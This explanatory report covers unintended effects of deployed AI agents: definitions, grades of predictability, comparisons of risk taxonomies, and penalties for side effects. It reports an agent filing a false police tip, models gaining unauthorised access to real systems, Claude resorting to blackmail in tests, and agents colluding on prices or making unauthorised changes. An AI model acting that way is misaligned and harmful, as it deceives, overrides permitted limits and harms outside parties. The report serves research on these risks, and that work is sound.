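# Unintended Effects of Deployed AI Agents: Their Types and Which Can Be Predicted

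## What counts as an unintended effect, and what it means to predict one

An AI agent is a computer system that works through a task in steps. At each step, a language model (a program, trained on large amounts of text, that answers instructions with text or commands) chooses an action, the surrounding software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model for the next step. Businesses use agents to write software, answer customers and turn submitted documents into records, and individuals use them to run errands on the web. Agents also cause effects that nobody asked for, some trivial and some not. Whether anyone could have predicted an effect depends on the effect and on what "unintended" and "predict" mean.

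### What an agent is, and what deployment adds

Researchers have not settled on a definition. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, concedes as much in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) and makes do with a broad one: an AI system with tools that let it take actions. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, are stricter, and theirs is the definition to keep. An agent in their sense runs a loop. It plans how to make progress, acts with the tools it has, observes the outcome, and repeats. A system without the loop is no agent, however capable its model. ("Plans" describes a pattern in the output and implies nothing about a mind.)

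Suppose a programmer tells an agent to repair a failing test. The agent reads the error message, edits a file, runs the test, gets a different error and edits another file. Nobody could specify these steps in advance, because the second edit depended on the result of the first. Much of the difficulty of prediction arises because the programmer approves a goal and a set of permissions before the actions are known.

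A deployed agent uses real tools, so its mistakes can do damage that they could not do in a sealed test environment, where they only affect disposable files. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 prominent agents. To be included, a system must be able to write to a computer and choose its own tools, and it must have some autonomy, complex goals and a degree of generality. Staufer and colleagues point out that a chatbot often does harm through a person who acts on what it wrote, while an agent can do harm directly. Most agent actions are still low-risk. Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool by a model) and found that 73 percent appeared to have a human in the loop and 0.8 percent, or about 8,000 calls, appeared irreversible. These figures are rough, because a Claude model classified the calls and Anthropic could not see what its customers'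 systems did with the results.

Deployed agents also affect people who never agreed to deal with them. In a July 2026 test, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page concerned an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia and had a live police tip form. The model filled in the form and claimed to have seen someone "matching the description", although the website gave no description, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The tip ended up as spam and no investigator received it. The police were still angry, saying in Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) that such "cases involve real victims, grieving families". People often cannot tell that they are dealing with an AI, since most of the agents that Staufer and colleagues examined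 do not disclose it by default.

A firm can start any number of agents from one specification, and Reid and colleagues warn that a single flaw then recurs identically in all of them, which doesn't happen in a workforce of people who think for themselves. Agents from different firms are also more alike than they look, because nearly all of the 30 in the index rely on three families of models, GPT, Claude and Gemini. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate that the computing hardware produced over two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of top-tier agents at once. Running day and night, those agents would work as many hours a week as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. This is an estimate of capacity, and Li and Bye leave open whether there will be enough work for that many agents.

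### Unintended is not the same as unanticipated

An unintended effect of an agent is a result of deploying it that was no part of the deployer's purpose. What anyone expected does not come into it. An unanticipated effect is narrower: an unintended effect that the deployer did not foresee. Neither has to be bad. A help-desk agent's logs may happen to show which page of the manual confuses everybody. (Engineers use "side effect" more narrowly still, for a change that one agent makes to its surroundings and that its task did not require.)

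Crossing the two distinctions gives four cells, here with an invented customer-service agent.

| | Intended | Unintended |
|---|---|---|
| **Anticipated** | Customers get answers at night. | Some answers are wrong. The firm knew they would be and went ahead. |
| **Unanticipated** | Empty | Customers learn which phrases get them a refund, which nobody at the firm had thought of. |

One cell is empty because nobody can intend a result without having it in mind. People tend to forget the upper-right cell, which contains effects that are known about but not wanted. For example, a doctor may knowingly prescribe a drug that often causes nausea because the benefit outweighs it. Deployers of agents make the same kind of decision. Reid and colleagues observe that an organisation may accept a higher failure rate and apply fewer controls where the potential harm is minor.

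In ordinary usage, "unintended consequences" now suggests consequences that nobody foresaw, although people can foresee an effect without intending it. Even Robert K. Merton, the American sociologist whose 1936 article on "unanticipated consequences" began the modern study of the subject, later used "unintended" and "unanticipated" interchangeably. If the deployer did not foresee an effect, we should ask why not, and the remedy is better research. If the deployer did foresee it, we should ask why they went ahead, who was harmed and whether the benefit justified the harm. Using one word for both cases can make a decision look like an oversight. Daniel Ellsberg made this complaint about the Vietnam War in *Papers on the War* (1972). He argued that advisers had told American presidents in some detail what lay ahead, contrary to the popular story that the presidents had stumbled into a quagmire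 one small step at a time.

Acting despite foreseeing a bad effect is not always wrong. The doctrine of double effect, a rule in moral philosophy, permits it if the act is acceptable in itself, the person intends only the good effect, the bad effect is not the means to the good one, and the reason for acting is serious enough in proportion to the bad effect. Philosophers dispute the rule, but no one can apply it or any alternative to a choice whose bad effect everyone has put down to bad luck.

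### Why anticipation fails

Merton's article gives five reasons why people fail to anticipate the consequences of their actions. The examples below use invented agents, except for two that cite a source.

Ignorance is the simplest of Merton's sources of unintended effects. For example, the deployer of an agent that books hotel rooms might not know that one chain's website treats an abandoned form as a reservation. Merton recognized that finding things out takes time and effort and that people often have to act before they know enough, so he did not treat ignorance as simple negligence. He also included under ignorance the outcomes that depend on so many interacting circumstances that nobody could work them out. Mica (2015), in *The “Merton Classification” in Sociology of the Unintended and Unexpected*, lists complexity as a separate source. That seems better for agents, because more research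 removes plain ignorance but may do little about complexity. Mica's review of the later literature found that scholars variously accepted, extended and dropped Merton's list, and referred to one another only erratically.

Error means having the facts wrong or reasoning badly from them. Merton stressed the habit of assuming that what worked before will work again. For example, a shop might give its refund agent the written rules that its clerks used, even though the clerks also knew, without a rule, to stop at the tenth refund to one address. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports a real case. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner left a cybersecurity test environment connected to the internet, and models gained unauthorised access to real systems. Either organisation could have found out about the connection.

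Merton's third reason is what he called the "imperious immediacy of interest", in which someone wants the first result so much that they ignore the later ones. For example, a company might hurry out a sales agent for the December rush without asking what the agent will have promised customers by January. Basic values can also keep people from considering later effects, because an act that feels like a duty does not seem to need a forecast. Merton's example came from Max Weber's work on Protestant ascetics, whose hard work and thrift made them rich and so weakened their asceticism. Similarly, a hospital that believes on principle that every patient deserves an immediate answer might put an agent on its message line without considering that nurses will no longer see the worrying messages.

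The last reason is that a public prediction can change the outcome it describes. Merton cited Marx, whose forecast of growing misery among workers helped to spread the labour organisations that worked against that outcome. Similarly, if a newspaper predicts that shopping agents will buy every ticket on a site on Friday, the owner might block them on Thursday, and the prediction would fail. A prediction can also help to make itself come true. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that, after Claude resorted to blackmail in test scenarios, Anthropic looked for the cause and came to believe that it was internet text portraying AI as evil and bent on self-preservation. If Anthropic is right, people's fears about AI helped to produce the behaviour they feared.

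### Four grades of prediction

People can foresee an effect to different degrees, though the table above lists each effect only as anticipated or not. The doctor knows that the drug causes nausea, and perhaps in how many patients, but not whether this patient will be sick. The working scale below, which is this report's own, separates four things a person may know in advance. The refund agent and its figures are invented.

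| Grade | What one knows | For a refund agent | What the knowledge allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Kind** | That such an effect can occur | It may pay people who have no claim | Writing a rule or a test against it |
| **Conditions** | What brings it about | It does so when a customer pastes in an old receipt | Avoiding or watching those situations |
| **Rate or size** | How often, or how much | 3 wrong payments in 1,000, averaging $40 | Budgeting, insuring, deciding whether to deploy |
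| **Instance** | Which case, where and when | This payment, to this customer, tomorrow morning | Stopping it |

A forecaster can reach these grades in any order. Someone can know Anthropic's 0.8 percent rate of irreversible calls without knowing which calls will be irreversible or what leads to them. An engineer may know exactly what triggers a failure but not how often customers will trigger it.

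Road accidents, for example, are easier to predict in total than for individual drivers. Suppose a region has a million drivers and about 1,000 of them have a serious accident each year. The authorities know the kinds of accident and the conditions that lead to them (ice, alcohol, darkness, tired drivers). If accidents happen independently of one another, the typical year-to-year variation is about the square root of the expected number, here 32, so in most years the total will be within about 60 of 1,000. A hospital can use that estimate to staff its emergency ward. For a single driver, the same knowledge gives a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious accident that year. Predicting "no accident" for each driver would miss every accident, even though it would be right 999 times in 1,000.

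The total is steady only if the accidents are independent. One night of black ice can put fifty cars in the ditch. Copies of an agent are more likely to fail together than drivers are. Suppose 1,000 copies each have a 1 percent chance of a certain failure on a given day. If the failures are independent, about ten copies fail each day and rarely more than twenty. But suppose all the copies share a flaw that is triggered by a change to one popular website, and the change has a 1 percent chance of happening on any day. Then all 1,000 copies fail together on about one day in 100, and none fail on the other days. The average is still ten failures a day. Measuring the failure rate of one copy, however carefully, doesn't show a deployer which of these situations it is in.

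### What could have been known, and what the deployer knew

After an accident, people tend to say that nobody could have predicted it when they have evidence only that nobody did. What a deployer could have known depends on the evidence and methods available at the time and on how much effort it could fairly be expected to make, whereas what it did know depends on what particular people knew and what their files contained.

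The false tip in Philadelphia was more predictable at some grades than at others. The kind of effect was predictable. Anthropic had foreseen that the agent might do damage on the websites it visited. According to the company's account, which Bot Mutiny quotes, its instructions banned purchases, logins, new accounts, destructive submissions and the entry of personal details, but left the agent free to send in other forms. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, also from Anthropic, says that agents have more room to misread what users want. Anyone could have predicted the conditions by looking through a sample of random web pages and noticing how many have forms that go to a person. A trial on offline copies of such pages would probably have given some idea of the rate. Nobody could have predicted the instance, which involved a homicide page on July 18.

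The wording of the instructions doesn't show whether the people who wrote them had thought of forms. If they had, and didn't rule them out, the tip was unintended but anticipated. If they hadn't, it was unanticipated, though they could easily have found out that it might happen.

People may also learn of an effect late. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), the authorities criticised the company for taking two months to report the incident. A deployer that does not notice an effect cannot count it, so its next estimate of how often the effect occurs will be too low.

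Outsiders are worse placed to judge what a developer predicted, because little safety information is public. Staufer and colleagues looked for such information on 30 agents and found none for 135 of the 240 entries they tried to fill in. Only four of the agents came with a safety evaluation of the agent itself. Developers may well have run tests they did not publish, so an outsider can sometimes show that a developer could have known about an effect, but much more rarely that it did know. Memory is a poor substitute for documents, because people who have learned how something turned out overrate how foreseeable it was. The law has a separate standard, based on what a reasonable person should have foreseen. The best evidence of what a deployer predicted would be a dated note, written before launch, recording which effects it expected and at which grade.

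## How existing taxonomies sort the effects of AI agents

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) collects published classifications of AI risks, and its March 2026 edition includes 74 documents. Researchers sort effects by different criteria, such as who caused a harm, what the agents' objectives were, or which part of the system failed, so an effect that fits easily into one scheme may have no place in another.

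To compare the schemes, suppose a grocery chain deploys an agent that reads other firms' prices on the web, sets the chain's own prices and orders stock. Some suppliers and rival chains have agents too. Within a year the deployment has five effects that were no part of the chain's purpose:

- Overloaded website: the agent checks a small supplier's prices so often that the supplier's website stops working.
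- High prices: the chain's agent and a rival's agent settle on prices above the competitive level, although nobody agreed to do so.
- Lost skill: the chain's human buyers can no longer judge an order without the agent.
- False shortage: on an ordering platform that many firms share, a supplier's agent wrongly reports that rice is running out. The chain's agent triples its order, other chains' agents treat the big order as confirmation, and the rice does run out.
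- Less waste: the agent orders smaller amounts than the buyers used to, so the shops throw away less food.

### Cause, intent and timing

Slattery and colleagues extracted 1,725 risks from the 74 documents for a database, the MIT AI Risk Repository. They sort the risks by cause and, separately, by type of harm. They classify causes by which entity was responsible (a human, an AI system, or "other", which covers interactions between the two and unclear cases), whether the outcome was intentional, and whether the risk arises before or after deployment. They group the types of harm into seven domains with 24 subdomains, which include false information, overreliance on AI and multi-agent risks.

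Of the 1,480 risks that the MIT AI Risk Repository could sort by cause, it labels 35 percent unintentional and 35 percent intentional, and leaves the rest open. It places 62 percent after deployment and 13 percent before it. These figures measure how often authors write about a risk, since one that ten authors mention enters the database ten times, however rarely it occurs. In the repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, which sorts reported incidents into the same categories, 51 percent are labelled "intentional" and only 2 percent "pre-deployment". Incident reports are also skewed, since a fraud with a faked video makes the news more easily than an agent that slightly overcharges shoppers.

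Taxonomies also differ in what they call "unintentional." Slattery and colleagues define it as an unexpected outcome of pursuing a goal, and "intentional" as an expected one. Read literally, that makes the overloaded website intentional if an engineer had warned the grocery chain about it and the managers went ahead anyway. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) goes by what the agent's operator sought, so the warning would make no difference. Its examples of unintentional harm include a similar case, in which a misconfigured price-monitoring agent overwhelms another firm's system.

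On average, a document covers 8 of the 24 subdomains, and only 7 percent of the documents include multi-agent risks. A deployer who relied on just one of these documents would probably miss the false shortage.

### The agents' objectives

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) covers only risks that a single agent could not cause in essentially the same way. It sorts them into three failure modes, first by whether people want the agents to cooperate and then by whether the agents have the same objectives.

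Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same objective fail to act in compatible ways. Hammond and colleagues demonstrated this by training one language model to follow the American rule of pulling over to the right for emergency vehicles, and another to follow the Indian rule of pulling over to the left. Although each model had learned a good rule, the pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

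Conflict, broadly defined, occurs when agents with partly different objectives fail to cooperate, and at least one of them could have done better without any other doing worse. Collusion is cooperation where people want competition, as with the high grocery prices.

Hammond and colleagues then list seven risk factors, which are conditions that can lead to these failures.

| Risk factor | Meaning |
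|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Some agents have information that others lack |
| Network effects | A small change in the agents or their connections greatly changes how the whole group behaves |
| Selection pressures | Training, or the choices of those who deploy and use agents, favours undesirable behaviour |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents that adapt to one another produce feedback loops and unpredictable behaviour |
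| Commitment and trust | Agents cannot make credible promises, so they miss gains that all could have shared |
| Emergent agency | A combination of harmless agents has goals or capabilities that none has alone |
| Multi-agent security | Groups of agents create new openings for attackers |

Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that the factors overlap, and they label their case studies accordingly. They file price collusion among German petrol stations under collusion, selection pressures and emergent agency. They assign two risk factors (network effects and destabilising dynamics) but no failure mode to the 2010 Flash Crash, a sudden fall in American share prices in which automated trading played a part.

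Based on their scheme, they expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as models get better at communicating and reasoning about one another. Conflict and collusion may get worse, because these problems come from the agents' objectives, which greater capability does not fix.

### Who governs the agents

Reid and colleagues sort deployments by how much common governance the agents have. Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent and can inspect or change any of them, but errors can still cascade from one agent to the next. Under federated governance, several organisations accept shared rules, as on the rice-ordering platform. Each controls only its own agents and must deal with organisations whose incentives may conflict with its own. An open environment has no central authority, and an agent may deal with unknown parties that nobody can vouch for. The two chains'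 agents interact in an open environment when they read each other's prices on the public web.

An organisation's tier depends on where it decides to deploy agents, so it can know its tier before launch. It can then work out which risks to study and which of those it could control alone. Most deployments are still simple. When Reid and colleagues consulted firms in mid-2026, they found that few of them deliberately connected agents to one another.

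Within each tier, the taxonomy links risk factors to the failure modes they cause and the consequences that follow. In the false shortage, the risk factor is that agents on the platform accept stock reports without checking them. The failure mode is the spread of the wrong report, and the consequence is empty shelves. The grocery chain could try to prevent the failure by comparing reports with warehouse records, or limit the damage by capping orders. Several risk factors can contribute to the same failure, and each can also contribute to other failures. The grocery chain can discover the risk factor before launch, even though it cannot know when a wrong report will arrive.

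### Engineering faults

*Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* (Bryan, Severi and colleagues, April 2025) lists 27 failure modes. Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, compiled them by examining existing and planned agent designs for ways each could fail. The taxonomy sorts them by two distinctions. The first separates security failures, which damage the confidentiality, availability or integrity of the system, from safety failures, which typically harm users or society. The second separates novel failures, which occur only in agents, from existing ones, which also occur in other AI systems but matter more in agents.

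| | Safety | Security |
|---|---|---|
| **Novel** | 4 modes, such as organisational knowledge loss | 6 modes, such as impersonation of an agent |
| **Existing** | 7 modes, such as hallucination (false output presented as fact) | 10 modes, such as incorrect permissions |

Bryan and colleagues separately list eight effects that the failures can have. One is an impact outside the environment where the agent was supposed to work, which they note could be positive. Failures and effects are not fully separate categories, since knowledge loss appears in both lists. Reid and colleagues would classify incorrect permissions as a risk factor, because an agent with too many permissions may never misuse them.

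Microsoft's taxonomy has an advantage over the others because the company later checked its predictions. *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) describes the first version as largely forward-looking. It reports that a year of attacks on deployed agents confirmed some predictions, falsified others and revealed failures that nobody on the team had anticipated. Microsoft added seven categories, including attacks through images on an agent's screen and attacks through the outside tools that agents rely on.

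The check is less informative than it could have been because Microsoft's announcement covers the seven additions but not the predictions that failed, so outsiders cannot work out a success rate. The additions also all concern security, as one would expect from a red team. Its job is to attack systems, so it would have little chance to notice effects such as buyers slowly losing their skills.

### Whether any scheme grades predictability

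*A Criminology of Machines* (Campedelli, 2025) comes closest to sorting effects by predictability. It divides the deviant, unlawful or criminal behaviour of groups of AI agents into two types. In maliciously aligned systems, people build agents to pursue illegal ends. In unplanned emergent deviance, harmful behaviour arises when agents designed with good intentions interact. Campedelli rates predictability "higher" for malicious systems, because the outcome follows the design, and "lower" for emergent deviance, which may appear only under particular conditions that people often fail to foresee.

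The ratings seem right as a broad comparison, but they depend on who is predicting. Criminals who build a system to empty bank accounts can predict what it will do, while their victims cannot. The lower rating also covers cases where people know very different amounts about what could happen. Campedelli's example of emergent deviance is price collusion by algorithms, and he cites the German petrol market as a real case. This kind of effect is therefore known, and the grocery chain could look out for it. But the chain may not know under what conditions its own agent would collude, or how far prices would rise.

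The other schemes have no such rating, though some make a similar distinction. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) marks each harm in an incident as actual or potential. It also mentions a taxonomy of language-model risks by Weidinger and colleagues that separates observed risks from anticipated ones. Both divisions concern whether something has happened yet, which doesn't determine how predictable it is, since a common effect can still be a surprise each time and one that has never occurred may be easy to foresee.

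*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) states that safety tests of single agents cannot predict collusion, cascading failures or leaks of information between agents. This claim covers only one method of prediction, and even so it may be too strong, because a test of one agent could at least reveal that it believes unchecked stock reports. The study of complex systems does have scales of predictability, such as Jochen Fromm's types of emergence, which range from predictable to unpredictable. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) assumes that similarly structured systems have similar emergent effects.

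### The grocery chain under five schemes

The table shows where the five effects fall in each scheme. "None" means the scheme has no class for the effect, and "or" marks a cell where two labels fit equally well.

| Effect | Slattery and colleagues (type of harm) | Hammond and colleagues | Reid and colleagues | Bryan and colleagues | Campedelli |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overloaded website | Lack of capability or robustness | None | None | Misinterpretation of instructions, or excessive agency | None |
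| High prices | Multi-agent risks | Collusion | Open environment | None | Unplanned emergent deviance |
| Lost skill | Overreliance, or loss of human agency | None | None | Organisational knowledge loss | None |
| False shortage | Multi-agent risks, or false information | Conflict, or network effects alone | Federated governance | Hallucination | Unplanned emergent deviance |
| Less waste | None | None | None | None | None |

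The schemes agree most on the high prices, which four of the five attribute to interactions between agents. Bryan and colleagues have no class for them because nothing malfunctions and each agent does what its owner asked. The false shortage gets more labels because it happened in several steps. "Hallucination" fits the supplier's first wrong report, and "network effects" fits the way the report spread. Campedelli's scheme groups the high prices with the false shortage, although a firm would look for them in different places and prevent them differently.

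Only two schemes have a class for lost skill, since the others deal mainly with what agents do to one another. None has a class for reduced waste, because every scheme lists risks, failures or crimes. That makes sense for people who want to prevent harm, but a deployer who wants to know how an agent will affect the business also needs to foresee the benefits.

### Overlapping classes and disagreeing coders

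Classes are more useful when each effect belongs to only one, but few taxonomies achieve this. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a list for people who audit AI systems, puts "unintended consequences" under the actions of an agent and "emergent behavior" under groups of agents, although emergent behaviour is usually unintended. Slattery and colleagues keep their causal labels exclusive, but only by including "other", which covered 21 percent of the risks when they sorted by entity. They acknowledge that their types of harm overlap. One participant in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, objected to treating multi-agent systems as a separate risk and called them "more a catalyst of other risks". The false shortage fits that description, because the agents spread an error that could have stayed small.

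Even when classes do not overlap on paper, people may apply them differently. Researchers measure this by having two coders label the same cases independently and calculating Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the coders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If they agree on 70 percent of cases and would agree on 40 percent by chance, κ is 0.30 / 0.60, or 0.5. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

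In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026), one of the two coders was a language model, and agreement (kappa) began at only 0.3 to 0.4, largely because some cases fell on the boundaries between classes. A second person later practised on separate material and then labelled 280 items without seeing the earlier labels. Agreement between the two people ranged from 0.61 to 0.79, depending on what they were labelling. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), the three annotators also practised first, and they reached 0.62 on a version of kappa for more than two coders when choosing the main category of a failure. They had only four categories, condensed from the 14 failure modes in a taxonomy by Cemri and colleagues. *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes those 14 modes as grouped under system design, misalignment between agents, and the checking of finished tasks.

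Labellers seem to agree more when a taxonomy covers a narrow subject. Two experts sorted the failures of medical AI teams for *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025), and their agreement averaged 0.76 over 330 cases. Fine distinctions between classes seem to lower agreement. In *BenchTrace* (2026), two AI models labelled failures in six tasks with a kappa between 0.23 and 0.64. *BenchTrace* attributes low agreement to the more complicated sets of classes.

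All these figures come from sorting failures that had already happened, mostly with a full record of the agents' actions available. Sorting imagined effects before launch is probably harder. The broad taxonomies have been tested less. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that they have not checked whether independent users can apply theirs reliably. Abercrombie and colleagues measured agreement over more than 1,000 labels for 39 incidents, but only among members of their own working group.

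Agreement between coders would not make a class useful for prediction. They could agree perfectly on which failures happened on a Tuesday, for example, without being able to predict any. To be useful, a class must be one that a deployer can assign in advance, and it must narrow down what to expect. The tiers of Reid and colleagues and the objectives in Hammond and colleagues' scheme meet the first requirement and partly meet the second, because they point to certain kinds of failure, but they don't give a failure rate. In the driving experiment, the failure mode was miscoordination throughout, but the failure rate rose from 5 to 77.5 percent when the training changed. Slattery and colleagues record neither the likelihood nor the severity of any risk. Microsoft advises builders to ask whether each failure mode can occur in their own system and under what conditions. The answers would give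 them the first two grades of prediction but not the rate.

### A division by mechanism

Sorting effects by the mechanism that produces them is more useful for prediction, because the mechanism determines what a deployer should examine beforehand.

| Mechanism | How the effect comes about | In the grocery chain |
|---|---|---|
| **Single-agent design** | One agent's model, instructions and tools are enough to produce it | Overloaded website, less waste |
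| **Market incentives** | It follows from what is profitable for those who deploy agents | High prices |
| **Human adaptation** | People or organisations change what they do because of the agent | Lost skill |
| **Interaction between agents** | Agents act on one another's outputs | False shortage |

The chain could discover the overload by running its agent alone against a copy of a small website. To anticipate high prices, it would have to study who competes with whom and what each firm gains by undercutting the others. A short trial would miss the loss of skill, which takes months. The false shortage might not appear until several firms' agents ran together.

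A simple way to assign an effect to a cause is to imagine removing one element and ask whether the effect would still occur. The website would go down even if no other firm had an agent, there were no competition, and the staff never changed their habits, which leaves the agent's design as the cause. The false shortage would not occur without the supplier's agent and the other chains' agents.

The same exercise shows that many effects have more than one mechanism. The high prices would probably disappear if neither chain profited from them, but they might also disappear if the rival went back to setting prices by hand once a month. They depend on both market incentives and interaction, but are in the market class because the profit explains why they last.

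Human adaptation is especially hard to separate from the other effects. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026) presents a taxonomy of workplace risks and reports that most of them arise from how agents and people work together. Its evidence is 8,356 generated scenarios, 222 recorded incidents and 11 failures from a live test, so about 97 percent of the cases are hypothetical. Still, human adaptation could plausibly mix with other effects at the grocery chain. Rivals' agents place orders within seconds, so the managers stop requiring a buyer's approval, and the buyers get out of practice. When the wrong report about rice arrives, nobody at the chain can tell that it makes no sense. To predict the empty shelves, the chain would have had to foresee the pressure from its rivals, the decline in its buyers' skills and the behaviour of other firms' agents.

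## Side effects of a single agent and how often they can be expected

Engineers use "side effect" narrowly to mean a change an agent makes to its surroundings that its task did not require. The grocery chain's agent caused one when it overloaded a supplier's website. A deployer can look for side effects before launch by running the agent alone, but estimating how often they will happen after launch is much harder.

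### Why agents disturb what nobody mentioned

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), which shaped much of the later research, describes a hypothetical robot that earns a reward for moving a box across a room where a vase of water stands on the shortest path. The reward depends only on the box, so the robot gains nothing by avoiding the vase and may have a reason to hit it if going around takes longer. The designer could add a rule about vases, but that rule wouldn't protect other things in the room, such as a laptop or a cat. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) quotes the earlier paper's warning that such an agent might cause major disruption for "even a tiny advantage for the task at hand".

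Side effects can also occur when an agent has incomplete knowledge of its surroundings. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, by Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, describes self-driving cars in Boston that were programmed not to hit obstacles and stopped because seagulls standing in the street would not move. The goal of avoiding obstacles was sound, but the cars lacked the knowledge that edging forward can startle the birds into moving. The developers later added it.

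A deployer can learn what a goal leaves out by asking the people affected what they would mind, but somebody has to inspect the agent's surroundings to learn what the agent doesn't know about them. Saisubramanian and colleagues mention a robot vacuum cleaner that caught the hair of a woman asleep on the floor in South Korea, a problem that became known only once people in Asia were using the product.

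They classify side effects by seven properties. The examples here are invented and concern an agent that tidies a shared folder.

| Property | Range | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Mild to safety-critical | It renames a file, or deletes the payroll |
| Reversibility | Reversible or irreversible | It moves a file, or deletes the only copy |
| Avoidability | Avoidable or unavoidable | It could leave drafts alone, but it cannot open a file without changing the "last opened" date |
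| Frequency | Common or rare | It happens on every run, or only at year-end |
| Stochasticity | Deterministic or probabilistic | Moving a file always breaks the links to it, but the agent only sometimes picks the wrong duplicate |
| Observability | Full, partial or none | The agent gets an error message, or never learns that a colleague's link broke |
| Exclusivity | Prevents the task or does not | It fills the disk and stops, or finishes and leaves the damage behind |

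A deployer who knows all the conditions under which a side effect occurs can predict every instance if the effect is deterministic, but only its rate if it is probabilistic. People can count how often the effect occurs only if they can observe it.

Saisubramanian and colleagues point out that side effects which leave the task unharmed are especially hard to spot at design time. A test that checks only whether the agent finished its task will miss them. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measures how often this happens, using 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task has a list of the changes the user has authorised, and a program compares every change the agent makes with that list. Across 11 models, 15.2 percent of runs included an unauthorised change, such as cancelling a whole series of meetings when the user wanted to cancel one. Among runs that met the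 user's goal, the share was 12.8 percent. That figure overstates a little how often successful runs have side effects, because the benchmark automatically counts the goal as met when a request is ambiguous and the agent should have asked what the user meant. On clear requests, 4.1 percent of successful runs included an unauthorised change.

### A penalty for disturbing other goals

Turner and colleagues proposed a way to discourage side effects without listing them, which they call attainable utility preservation. The agent receives its usual reward minus a penalty. The penalty grows with how much an action changes the agent's ability to pursue other goals, compared with doing nothing:

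R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

PENALTY(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Here s is the current situation, a is the action, and ∅ means doing nothing. R is the reward for the task. Each Qᵢ measures how well the agent could achieve some other goal i if it took the action and then did its best to pursue that goal. SCALE is the sum of the Qᵢ for doing nothing, and dividing by it keeps the penalty from depending on the units. The designer chooses the weight λ.

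Suppose an agent has to free disk space and receives a reward of 0.01 for each gigabyte it frees. It can delete a 40-gigabyte cache (temporary copies that make pages load faster) or 90 gigabytes of backups. The designer has supplied three other goals. All the numbers are invented.

| | Do nothing | Delete the cache | Delete the backups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for the task | 0 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
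| Could restore a lost file | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Could load pages quickly | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Could install a large program | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Total change from doing nothing | 0 | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| Change divided by scale (2.0) | 0 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| **Score if λ = 0.5** | 0 | 0.325 | **0.55** |
| **Score if λ = 1.5** | 0 | **0.175** | −0.15 |
| **Score if λ = 3** | **0** | −0.05 | −1.20 |

The agent deletes the backups when there is no penalty, and still does so at a penalty weight of 0.5. At 1.5 it clears the cache, as the user would want. At 3 it does nothing, because even clearing the cache changes too much. The useful weights in this example run from about 0.9 to 2.7, but the designer cannot work out that range from the task.

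Freeing space also makes it easier to install a large program, and the method penalises that gain just as it would a loss. Turner and colleagues chose to penalise gains because an agent that disables its own off-switch becomes better able to pursue almost any goal, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this.

Turner and colleagues tested the method in five small grid worlds, where an agent moves between cells and can, for example, push a crate into a corner from which nobody can retrieve it. Although the other goals were random, the agents tended to reach their targets without the side effect, and as few as five random goals were enough. The researchers take this as evidence that the ability to pursue one goal goes along with the ability to pursue many others, just as a broken vase is bad for every plan that involves the vase.

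### What the penalty needs someone to foresee

Random goals only partly free the designer from having to think of the right ones. If "restore a lost file" is missing from the table, the scale falls to 1.1, and at a weight of 1.5 the backups score 0.22 and the cache −0.01, so the agent deletes the backups. In a grid world, a random goal can depend on any feature because the program describes the whole world in a few cells. On a real computer, someone must decide which features the description includes. If it omits whether a backup exists, no goal can depend on that.

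The designer must also choose a baseline with which to compare the results of an action. Turner and colleagues consider three. Comparing with the starting state penalises the agent for changes that would have happened anyway, such as a colleague saving new files during the clean-up. Comparing with a world in which the agent had never acted avoids that problem but gives the agent an incentive to undo its work after collecting the reward. In their example, a robot earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt and then throws the vase away, because without the robot it would have ended up as rubbish. The disk agent could similarly free 40 gigabytes, collect its reward and fill the space with junk. Turner and colleagues prefer the third baseline, which compares acting with doing nothing from the current state at each step and so removes the incentive to undo finished work.

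This baseline can miss delayed effects. If the agent changes a setting on Monday that causes a scheduled job to wipe the backups on Friday, a comparison one step ahead on Monday may show almost no difference. The simplest version of the method failed one of the five grid-world tests for this reason. Versions that simulate later steps can compare the later outcomes if the simulation includes the scheduled job.

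### What became of such measures

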